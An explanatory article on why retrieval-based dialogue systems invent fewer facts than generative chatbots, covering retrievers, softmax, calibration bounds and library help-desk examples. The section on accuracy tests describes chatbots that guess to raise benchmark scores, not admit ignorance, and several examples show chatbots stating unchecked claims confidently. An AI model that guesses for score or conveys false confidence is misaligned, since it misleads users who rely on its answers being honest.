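# Why retrieval-based dialogue systems hallucinate less than generative chatbots, and where that advantage runs out

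## What are retrieval-based, generative and retrieval-augmented chatbots?

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Libraries, banks and shops use chatbots for routine inquiries, and general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT take questions on almost any subject. Chatbots sometimes make statements that are fluent and plausible but wrong, which researchers call hallucinations. How often this happens depends partly on how the chatbot produces its replies. A retrieval-based dialogue system selects a reply that somebody has already written, while a generative chatbot composes its own. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines retrieval with generation by fetching documents and using them to compose a reply.

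Take a public library whose online help desk receives the question "When do you close on Saturday?" The right answer is 5 p.m.

If the help desk is retrieval-based, library staff have written a pool of replies in advance, called the reply pool, which includes "On Saturdays the library closes at 5 p.m." A retriever, the component that scores stored items against the conversation, ranks that sentence highest, and the user receives it unchanged. The scoring can range from a simple rule to a group of machine-learning classifiers, but Tammewar, Pamecha and colleagues (2018), in *Production Ready Chatbots*, stress that such systems "only pick a response from a fixed set". The replies don't have to be written specially. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, describe the usual research practice of treating every reply in the training conversations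 as a candidate.

The pool's coverage, the share of users' questions for which it holds a right answer, limits what the system can do. If nobody wrote a reply about Saturdays, the best remaining option is to abstain, which means telling the user that no answer is available and perhaps offering to fetch a librarian. The system can also fail when the pool does hold a suitable reply. Tammewar and colleagues worked at Haptik, an Indian company with a personal-assistant app. A system of handwritten conversation paths and canned replies there handled almost 70% of conversations about reminders. The rest failed because users misspelled words, mixed languages, changed the subject or left the expected path.

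A generative chatbot builds its reply piece by piece instead of selecting a stored sentence. It chooses each piece from a probability distribution over text that it learned in training. The survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) includes in its definition that a generated reply may not appear in the training text. If a user asks when the library closes on Saturday, the chatbot might write "The library closes at 5 p.m." or "The library closes at 6 p.m." Both are good English, and the library's timetable can influence the choice only if it was in the training data.

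*How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* tests this design on 58 questions that people had emailed to McGill University's music library. The February 2023 version of ChatGPT answered them without web search, and its training data ended in September 2021. One user wanted a book that McGill did not own. ChatGPT, which had been instructed to reply as a McGill librarian, confirmed that the library did not have the book, although it could not check the catalog. It was most likely repeating what the user had written.

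With RAG, the help desk looks up the library's opening-hours page and passes it to a generative model, which writes the answer. Rodriguez, Szydlowski and Cai (2025) describe in *Library-Led AI* how the chatbot they built at San José State University works. A retriever matches the question with two to four documents from the library's collection. The program then builds a prompt from the question, the documents, any earlier turns of the conversation, and standing instructions to answer from the documents. A large language model, the kind of generative model behind ChatGPT, uses this prompt to write the reply.

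The San José library's earlier chatbot, Kingbot, was of the older kind. It launched in September 2020 and matched questions to prewritten responses about library services. Students liked it, but after ChatGPT appeared they began to ask it things like "What is pi?" Its successor, KingbotGPT, opened to the public in September 2024. The staff loaded Kingbot's questions and answers into the new document collection, along with copies of the library's web pages, so a language model can now rephrase answers that Kingbot would have given word for word.

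A chatbot can have the right page and still answer incorrectly. *It Takes a Village* (Estes, Twomey and Johnson, 2024) describes a ChatGPT-based chatbot at the University of Delaware that drew on the library's web pages. The chatbot also needed the current date to get opening hours right, so a nightly job added the date to its instructions. Invented and other incorrect web links remained the largest cause of unsatisfactory answers, even though its instructions prohibited fake ones.

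Many working systems mix the designs. *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (Boussaha, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) describes Alibaba's customer chatbot AliMe, which returned the best stored answer if its score cleared a threshold and otherwise generated a new one. According to OCLC Research's *Implementing an AI reference chatbot at the University of Calgary Library*, that library's chatbot has over 1,000 custom replies and, since February 2023, a language model that writes others. In such systems, the protection that comes from selecting stored text applies only to the selected replies.

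Chatbots deployed in the 2010s commonly selected their replies from a pool, which Tammewar and colleagues attributed to a low tolerance for errors. Even Microsoft's XiaoIce, which had a neural generator, also kept a database of human query-and-response pairs, as *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) explains. Generation took over from about 2020. In January of that year, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Google's Meena, a generative chatbot whose replies human judges found more sensible and specific than those of XiaoIce and other established systems. Chatbots later gained web search, which OpenAI opened to all ChatGPT users in December 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic later extended search to free users of its assistant Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings web search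 to free Claude users*. Most assistants can now search, and ChatGPT may do so automatically, according to OpenAI's help page.

### Fetching a reply and fetching evidence

In this literature, "retrieval" refers to two operations, which Roller and colleagues call dialogue retrieval and knowledge retrieval. Dialogue retrieval fetches a reply that a person once wrote in a conversation. Knowledge retrieval fetches evidence, which in their experiments was a sentence from Wikipedia. At the help desk, dialogue retrieval returns "On Saturdays the library closes at 5 p.m.", while knowledge retrieval returns the opening-hours page.

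The risk of hallucination depends on who wrote the text the user reads. A retrieval-based system returns the retrieved text itself, whereas a RAG system returns text that a model wrote after retrieval, and that model can depart from the retrieved text or ignore it. When Roller and colleagues gave a generator retrieved replies as input, it tended to ignore them, so the researchers replaced the retrieved reply with the correct one in a set share of the training examples.

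The best-known finding on retrieval and hallucination in chatbots comes from *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), which reports that giving generative models passages retrieved from Wikipedia cut hallucinated responses by over 60%. Every model that the annotators judged, with or without those passages, wrote its own replies, so the result does not directly measure hallucination in systems that select existing replies.

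### Two senses of "hallucination"

Researchers mainly use "hallucination" to mean either a statement that is false about the world or one that the system's source does not support. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls these factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. The source-based sense is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation research, where systems sometimes produced sentences unrelated to the text they were translating. As language models became more capable, researchers increasingly applied the word to any fluent statement that was factually wrong.

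A sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. Suppose the library's web page lists only the Saturday closing time, and a RAG help desk writes, "We close at 5 p.m., and there is free parking behind the building." If the parking exists, the reply is true, but the page does not support the part about parking. If the page is out of date and lists 4 p.m., it fully supports the reply "We close at 4 p.m.," even though that reply is false.

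In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count any part of a summary that the article does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. They call the true ones "factual hallucinations". For example, a BBC article described a contest to become a candidate for mayor of London but did not mention the year of the election. One model's summary gave the year as 2016, which was correct.

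True additions were rare, though. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinated text in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. When a summary added material from outside the article, that material was wrong over 90% of the time. For those models, a lack of support was a strong sign that a statement was false, which may be one reason people switch so easily between the two senses.

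A source can also contradict facts about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify which facts count as true and how to decide between sources that disagree. Without that, they point out, it is unclear what the figure in a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures.

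Studies of chatbots define hallucination differently. Shuster and colleagues asked annotators whether any of a reply was "factually incorrect" or mixed up separate ideas, which is mainly a question of whether the reply is true. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a hallucination as a claim that neither the documents supplied to the model nor the knowledge it absorbed in training supports. A reply with such support is called "grounded". In the narrower sense that suits RAG, a reply is grounded if the document that the system received or cites supports it, whether or not that document is true, so the help desk's "4 p.m." is grounded.

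### Invented claims, source errors and mismatches

When a chatbot's bad answer sends someone to a locked library, at least three different faults could be responsible, so "hallucination" is too imprecise a word for the cause.

The chatbot may have made an invented claim, a false or unsupported statement that the model itself composed. A generative help desk that writes "We close at 6 p.m. on Saturdays" has invented the closing time, since nobody at the library ever wrote it. A RAG help desk can do the same even when it has retrieved the correct page. In one of the McGill questions, a user was trying to identify a recording of a Mozart quintet by the "Menuhin Ensemble". ChatGPT wrongly replied that this was a student ensemble at McGill and suggested asking the university's music school for a copy.

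A source error is a false statement that the system passes on from a stored reply or a fetched document. If the library moved its Saturday closing time from 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. and nobody updated the text, a retrieval-based system will repeat the old time verbatim and a RAG system will reword it. One of the chatbots that Shuster and colleagues tested described the former footballer Thierry Henry as the current manager of the French club Monaco. He had left the job by then, but the researchers' copy of Wikipedia dated from when he still held it, so checking the reply against that copy would not have revealed the error.

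In a mismatch, the reply is true as written but false, misleading or irrelevant as an answer to the user's question. For example, staff might write "We're open until 8 p.m." to answer a question about weeknights. If the retriever returns that reply to someone asking about Saturday, when the business closes at 5 p.m., the answer is wrong, even though the pool contains no false statement and no model composed one.

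Fixing one chatbot error can introduce another. The Calgary chatbot once wrongly told a user that it was not possible to return a book recently declared lost, a point the library's website did not cover. Because at least fifteen different circumstances can surround a lost item, the staff chose not to spell them all out. Instead, they wrote a rule that answers any question containing words like "lost" and "book" with a stored message giving an email address for inquiries about lost books. The message doesn't include any lending rules, so it cannot misstate them. But because the rule only matches words, it would presumably send the same message to a reader looking for a book about lost cities.

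## Why can a system that picks from a fixed pool not invent a fact?

Calgary's rule about lost books chooses a stored message by matching words, while a neural retriever computes a numerical score for every stored reply. The scores can be as wrong as the rule, but a bad score can only lead the system to pick the wrong stored reply, not to produce a new sentence.

### How a retriever chooses a reply

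A neural network first turns the conversation into a list of numbers, called a vector. It does the same for each stored reply. To score a reply, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives their inner product:

score(conversation, reply) = vector(conversation) · vector(reply)

Real vectors often hold hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. The question "When do you close on Saturday?" might become (2, 1), the reply "On Saturdays the library closes at 5 p.m." might become (3, 1.1), and the weeknight reply "We're open until 8 p.m." might become (1.5, 1). The question's inner product with the Saturday reply is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.1 = 7.1, and with the weeknight reply it is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4.0. The user would get the Saturday reply because it has the higher score.

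Researchers call this design a bi-encoder because it encodes the conversation and the reply separately. It is fast because the program can compute the vectors of all stored replies in advance and only has to encode the conversation when a new question arrives. But it must compress the whole conversation into one vector before comparing it with any reply, which loses some detail.

A cross-encoder joins the conversation and one stored reply into a single text and runs the network on it. The network can then relate each word of the reply to each word of the question, and might detect that "We're open until 8 p.m." has nothing to match "Saturday". But the program can't prepare anything in advance, so with 100,000 stored replies, it has to run the network 100,000 times for every question.

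In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) proposed the poly-encoder, a compromise that keeps one precomputed vector per reply but represents the conversation by several, up to 360 in their experiments. To score a reply, the model takes a weighted average of the conversation vectors, with more weight on those that best match the reply, and computes the inner product of that average and the reply's vector. If a user has asked about a lost card and then about Saturday, the score for a reply about opening hours can depend mostly on the question about Saturday.

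They compared the designs on conversations between people who were each playing a made-up character. The model had to find the reply that the speaker really gave among 20 candidates, of which 19 came at random from other conversations. These are the results for the versions that they first trained on discussions from the website Reddit, with scoring times from a separate speed test:

| Design | Found the real reply | Time to score 100,000 replies, ordinary processors | Same, on a graphics processor |
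|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 0.16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Poly-encoder (360 vectors) | 86.8% | 0.84 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | about 37 minutes (estimate) | about 4 minutes (estimate) |

The cross-encoder is slightly more accurate, but 37 minutes is too long to wait for a library's closing time. A system can still use a slow network to rank a shortlist. Google's Smart Reply, which suggested short answers to emails, did this for a time. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) explain in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* that one version used inner products to pick out promising replies and a slower network to rank them. They later improved the inner-product model enough to drop the slower one.

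Even inner products take time to compute when the pool is very large. Finding the reply with the largest one is called maximum inner product search. To speed it up, Henderson and colleagues approximated each reply's vector with a combination of parts from a small standard set, so the program could look up most of the arithmetic. Their search found 99.89% of the 30 best replies and ran over ten times as fast as scoring the whole pool. When such a shortcut misses the best reply, the user gets a different stored reply, which may be less relevant, but the system still hasn't made it up.

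### What the scores measure

A retriever learns to score replies from real exchanges, each made up of a message and the reply somebody sent. It also needs examples of wrong replies, which usually come from the other exchanges in the same batch, the group of examples the program processes together. In a batch of 512, each message has one right reply and 511 wrong ones. The program has already computed all the vectors, so the extra comparisons take little computation.

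Training then adjusts the network to raise the right reply's probability. The program converts scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(reply | conversation) = e^score(reply) ÷ the sum of e^score over all candidate replies

The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the right reply's probability. It is close to zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

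Training a retriever with more wrong replies per message makes it more accurate. When Humeau and colleagues raised the number from 31 to 511, a bi-encoder's accuracy on the 20-candidate test rose from 81.0% to 83.3%. A cross-encoder can't reuse replies as easily because it must run the network again for each new pairing, and theirs trained with only 15 to 19 wrong replies per message.

Some of the replies borrowed as wrong answers are actually right. If two users in a batch both asked about Saturday, training treats each one's correct answer as a mistake for the other. Boussaha and colleagues call random selection "a very naive approach" that can distort both training and testing. Random selection also penalizes common replies, because they turn up as wrong answers more often than rare ones. Henderson and colleagues noticed that their model favored long, specific suggestions. For the email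 "Did you manage to print the document?", it ranked "It's printed." above the plainer "Yes, I did." They added a bonus for replies that were common in general. Users clicked on suggestions 67% as often as with Google's older system before the change, and 88% as often after it.

The score estimates how well a reply follows the conversation, based on what people wrote in similar exchanges. It doesn't measure whether the reply is true. If help desk staff gave the same wrong closing time for years, a retriever trained on their messages would score that wrong time highly.

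### Why a sentence outside the pool has probability zero

Suppose the library's pool holds four replies, and the retriever scores them for "When do you close on Saturday?" as follows:

| Stored reply | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On Saturdays the library closes at 5 p.m." | 7.1 | 1,212 | 0.94 |
| "We're open until 8 p.m." | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.04 |
| "The library closes on public holidays." | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.02 |
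| "You can renew your books online." | 1.5 | 4.5 | under 0.01 |

The numbers in the third column add up to about 1,296, and each reply's probability is its share of that total. "On Saturdays the library closes at 6 p.m." has no row in the table, so its probability is exactly zero and would stay zero even if the retriever were much worse.

A generative chatbot applies softmax to its vocabulary instead of to a list of finished replies. It repeats this for each new piece of text, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Because softmax always returns values above zero, every possible sequence of pieces, including every false one, has a probability above zero, as Peters and Martins (2021) point out in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*.

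After the words "On Saturdays the library closes at", a generator might give "5" a probability of 0.90 and "6" a probability of 0.06. If it picks the next piece at random according to these probabilities, about six users in a hundred will be told "6", which is wrong. A generator that always picks the most likely piece would write "5" every time. But if it had learned an old timetable, "6" might be the most likely piece, and every user would get the wrong time.

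Some generators do rule out pieces of text. Top-k sampling, a common method, keeps only a fixed number of the most likely pieces at each step. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) proposes replacing softmax with entmax, which can give a piece a probability of exactly zero. Peters and Martins used entmax in machine translation, where ordinary models often give an empty translation a higher probability than any other, and found that their models rarely gave it any probability. However, these methods remove text that the model scores as unlikely, and a wrong closing time is likely text after "closes at", so it could easily remain.

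To exclude invented facts for certain, the designer has to limit the output to approved replies. The protection comes from this limit, so it works even when a generative network scores the replies. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original Smart Reply system, which used a generative network that scored text word by word. The engineers arranged the approved replies in a tree that branched wherever two replies differed, and the program dropped any partial reply that left the tree. At the help desk, if the only stored reply beginning "On Saturdays the library closes at" continued with "5 p.m.", the program would discard "6" however highly the network rated it.

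A system is guaranteed to make no invented claims only if people wrote its pool and it returns the chosen reply unchanged. If the library's staff asked a language model to draft the pool, the model could invent a closing time, and the retriever would later pass it on as a source error.

The stored items don't have to be complete replies. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the principle to more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. Their system retrieves sections of papers, marks the passages that bear on the user's question, and shows the user only those passages, word for word. Because no model writes the answer, no model can add a false finding to it. An excerpt can still mislead if it leaves out an important condition from the sentence before it, such as "during the summer".

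*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a system that relaxes the rule slightly. A language model drafts a template for the answer, and the program fills it with exact sentences from clinical notes. The guarantee covers only those sentences. The model writes the words around them, so a phrase such as "because of this" could assert a connection that isn't in the notes.

### The errors that remain

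With invention excluded, a retrieval-based system's answer can be wrong in two ways:

P(wrong answer) = P(chosen reply false as written) + P(chosen reply true as written but mismatched)

A reply from a fixed pool can be wrong because it is false or because it is true but doesn't answer the question. No reply can be both, so the error rate is the sum of the two probabilities. If a help desk gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 repeat an out-of-date closing time and 70 are true but don't answer the question, its error rate is 2% + 7% = 9%. For a generative chatbot, the sum must also include invented claims.

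The first probability is not zero, because writers make mistakes and facts change, and the retriever's scores can't screen out the false replies.

Mismatches arise when the retriever overlooks the right reply or when the pool doesn't contain it. Removing the Saturday reply from the four-reply pool leaves the other scores unchanged, but the three remaining replies now share all the probability. "We're open until 8 p.m." rises from 0.04 to 0.65 without becoming any more suitable. Raw scores are also an unreliable guide. Henderson and colleagues note that adding the same amount to all of a message's scores leaves the training penalty unchanged, so a score of 4.0 may mean different things for different questions, which makes it harder to set a threshold for abstaining.

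The pool's coverage therefore limits how low the error rate can go. If the pool has a right answer for 90% of questions and the system always replies, at least 10% of its answers will be wrong, even with a perfect retriever.

Actual retrievers are far from perfect. The cross-encoder in the 20-candidate test failed to pick the real reply about 12% of the time. Some of the replies it picked instead may have been acceptable, but the test was also easier than real use, because Humeau and colleagues note that a finished system would search more than 100,000 replies.

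*Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023) tested chatbots for teaching Italian phrases such as "in front of the blue tree". Because generative models make factual errors, the study also tried a bi-encoder that chose among the tutors' replies in the training data. Human judges rated its replies about as correct as the human tutors' replies. Its main weakness was that its replies often didn't follow from what the student had just said. For example, it might correctly explain "behind" to a student who was working on "in front of". On an automatic measure of whether replies agreed with the lesson material, the bi-encoder scored 0.344, the lowest of the models tested, while the best generative model scored 0.680.

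Recski and colleagues ran into the same problem with research papers. They tested their system on 100 pairs of a query and a retrieved section. Human annotators had judged 47 of the sections relevant. The annotators had also marked about 65% of the words that the best model selected, and that model found 45% of all the marked words. One large language model that they tried as a selector returned text from 65 of the sections, so at least 18 of those were irrelevant. Their title calls the answers "hallucination-free", which is accurate in that the system doesn't invent claims, but a user may still receive a genuine quotation about something else.

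### What people can do with a finite pool

Somebody can read every reply in a fixed pool before anyone uses the system. At two minutes each, a librarian could check 200 replies in under seven hours. Nobody can check everything a generator might produce, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read.

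This difference matters when a chatbot needs official approval. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines how European rules on medical devices would apply to a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. If the chatbot follows a script, clinicians can review every response in advance. A generative model's responses are not known beforehand, which makes full validation difficult, and the researchers knew of no purely generative model that had obtained a classification under the rules. They add that when a system retrieves answers from an approved collection, its makers must also validate how it matches replies to questions. Reviewers can check whether each reply is true, but they cannot check every pairing of question and reply, because users can ask an unlimited number of questions.

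Errors are also easier to correct. If the stored reply gives 4 p.m. and the library now closes at 5 p.m., a librarian changes one sentence, the program recomputes its vector, and every later user who receives that reply gets the new time. A generative model working without documents has no single entry where the librarian could change the closing time.

The people who write the pool also decide how long the replies are. They can store three paragraphs on the fees for lost books, and the system will return all three as written. Boussaha and colleagues counted this as an advantage in 2019, when generators tended to produce short, general replies. Roller and colleagues addressed that tendency by preventing their generator from ending a reply before it reached a minimum length.

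With any fixed pool that people wrote, the system cannot invent a fact, and the writers control how long the replies are. But readers can be confident that the replies are true only if the pool is vetted, meaning that somebody has checked the replies in it. Many research systems instead use scraped pools, taken from old conversations such as technical-support chats, customer-service logs or social network discussions. Checking 100,000 such replies at two minutes each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Scraped pools are also harder to correct, because the same false claim may appear in dozens of differently worded replies, and each has to be fixed separately.

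Scraped replies can also depend on details of the conversations they came from. "Yes, we have it" was true of the book somebody once asked about, but may be false of the next one. In the conversations that Humeau and colleagues used, people played characters with descriptions such as "I love romantic movies", so a chatbot that takes its replies from this pool will make personal statements that were fictional from the start. The guarantee still holds, because no model invented these statements, but that does not make them true.

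Vetting a pool of replies keeps out false ones only if people check whether the replies are true. Google built Smart Reply's pool from a few million sentences that were common in users' emails. Kannan and colleagues wanted to keep out replies with bad grammar or the wrong tone, such as "your the best!" and "Leave me alone". Software grouped the sentences by purpose, and human raters checked whether each reply belonged in its group, for instance whether it was a way of saying thanks. They did not check whether the replies were true, and they could not have done so for a suggestion like "I'll be there", because only the person answering the email knew whether it was true. Smart Reply left it to that person to choose a suggestion or ignore them all.

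## Why do generative chatbots invent facts, especially in long answers?

A generative chatbot composes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there is no pool of replies for anyone to vet beforehand. Each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the help desk's model has written "On Saturdays the library closes at 6", it will probably continue with "p.m." because that usually follows a closing time, and nothing in this process checks the sentence against the library's timetable.

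Softmax gives every false sentence some probability, but few users would ever see one if all false sentences together had a one-in-a-million chance. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) therefore asked how much probability a model that predicts text well must give to false sentences.

### Predicting text and stating facts

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. As with the retriever, the penalty is a negative logarithm:

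loss = average of −log p̂(x)

Here x is a document from the training text and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting what people write. Truth affects the loss only to the extent that people write true statements more often than false ones.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A language model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard should rate "sandwich" and "salad" highly after "tuna", because people often write those words there. But if the same model makes up a sentence about who ate what, where and when, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

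The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if information it gives a certain probability appears about that often in real text. Some facts in new text are absent from the training text, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen.

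The rate of invented facts can be estimated with a statistical rule called the Good-Turing estimate: the share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are for people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of the birthday mentions in further text would then be for people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Roughly 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model writes will also be for such people, and it will nearly always get them wrong because it has no information about the dates.

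Kalai and Vempala proved that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections. One correction is small when there are many possible falsehoods for each fact, and the other is small when the training collection is large. They assumed the training text contains no errors, so cleaning up the data would not remove the problem.

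The result covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Arithmetic follows rules, so pretraining gives a model no statistical reason to get it wrong. Nor does pretraining give it a statistical reason to invent the titles of books and articles, because these usually appear many times in catalogs, reference lists and authors' CVs. Chatbots have often invented titles anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all.

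A model that planned entire documents would face the same statistical problem as one that writes a token at a time, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities. A bad opening can still do harm in practice, since a model that has begun "She was born on" must then produce some date.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to other kinds of error by comparing writing with a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label plausible statements as valid or erroneous. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which they again assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random.

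Any language model can do this task. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues proved that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that the model labels wrongly.
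- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are errors.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements that the model rates above 1/|E|. The model writes statements from this group with some probability, and real text contains them with some probability. δ is the difference between the two, ignoring its sign.

The proof considers the two ways a model can mislabel a statement. If it labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it labels valid statements as errors, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model's total probability for all statements at or below this threshold matches their share of real text, apart from a difference of δ. The |V| valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of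 2 appears because each half of the test has only half the weight in err_iiv.

Take one person whose birthday is missing from the training text. There are 365 possible statements, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. That is right for the false half of the test and wrong for the valid half, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero:

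err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

The model's real error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997, so the bound is almost exact here. Across many people, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong just after pretraining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. They asked three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

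Some errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The spelling is in the question, but the model receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. In terms of the bound, a model poorly suited to a task has a high err_iiv, whatever the reason.

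### Why a database with a calculator escapes

Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It would use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Working out δ shows that such a system doesn't contradict the bound.

Suppose the system always answers the question about the missing birthday with "I don't know", which now counts as a second valid response, while the training text always gives the date. The system puts all its probability on a response that real text never contains, so δ is 1. The value of err_iiv is still 0.5, because the system gives the correct date no probability. The bound becomes err ≥ 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so an error rate of zero satisfies it.

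A retrieval-based help desk avoids these errors in the same way. For example, a program might only copy statements about birthdays from an error-free collection that lacks 20% of the birthdays in new text. All of the program's output comes from the collection, compared with 80% of new text, so δ is 0.2 and cancels the 20% error rate that the bound would otherwise require. The program invents nothing because it isn't built to match the full range of what people write, so it can't help users who need something outside the collection.

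Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a model generated statements from the group above the threshold less often than they appear in real text, it could lower its loss by slightly raising all their probabilities and scaling the others down. δ is the absolute value of the slope of the loss for that adjustment, so a model that can make the adjustment will keep improving until δ is small.

Developers train a chatbot further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, and this post-training can make the model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. The bound therefore explains where inventions come from but doesn't prove that a finished chatbot must keep making them.

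### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Developers can teach a chatbot to say "I don't know", but chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing raises a model's average score if it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, a model averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining.

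*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten well-known tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

Accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, so it abstained on about 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on about half. The older model would rank first by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

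Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's confidence is 80%, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer. They want the main tests to use this rule because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing still raises their scores everywhere else.

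Their argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading. It doesn't measure how many of a chatbot's invented facts come from developers pursuing test scores rather than from other parts of training.

### Accuracy against range

A model that only repeats what it has seen avoids errors but can't say anything new. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied this tension in 2025, following work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Kalai and colleagues summarize the results as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

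In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version, a language is an infinite set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After each, an algorithm has to produce a valid string that the opponent has not revealed. If the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm will eventually stop making errors, but its output may cover a vanishing share of the language. A later algorithm covers half, the most that can be guaranteed. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied larger collections and let the algorithm keep making errors, or hallucinations, at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they found a collection that no algorithm can handle with fewer errors. They also found collections where tolerating hallucinations, at any rate, does not let an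 algorithm cover more of the language. These theorems concern infinite sets and long-run behavior, and they give no error rate for an actual chatbot.

### How errors add up

A reply about Saturday's closing time makes one claim, but a page about the library's history may make 30. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

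P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

With claims that are right 98% of the time, an answer of 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing an error, since 0.98^30 is about 0.55. Halving the error rate helps, but long answers remain risky:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of an error if 2% of claims are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

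The error rate per claim and the share of answers with any error can improve at different speeds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, on prompts where users had flagged errors, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. One would expect this gap if faulty answers often contain several errors, because removing one error still leaves the answer faulty.

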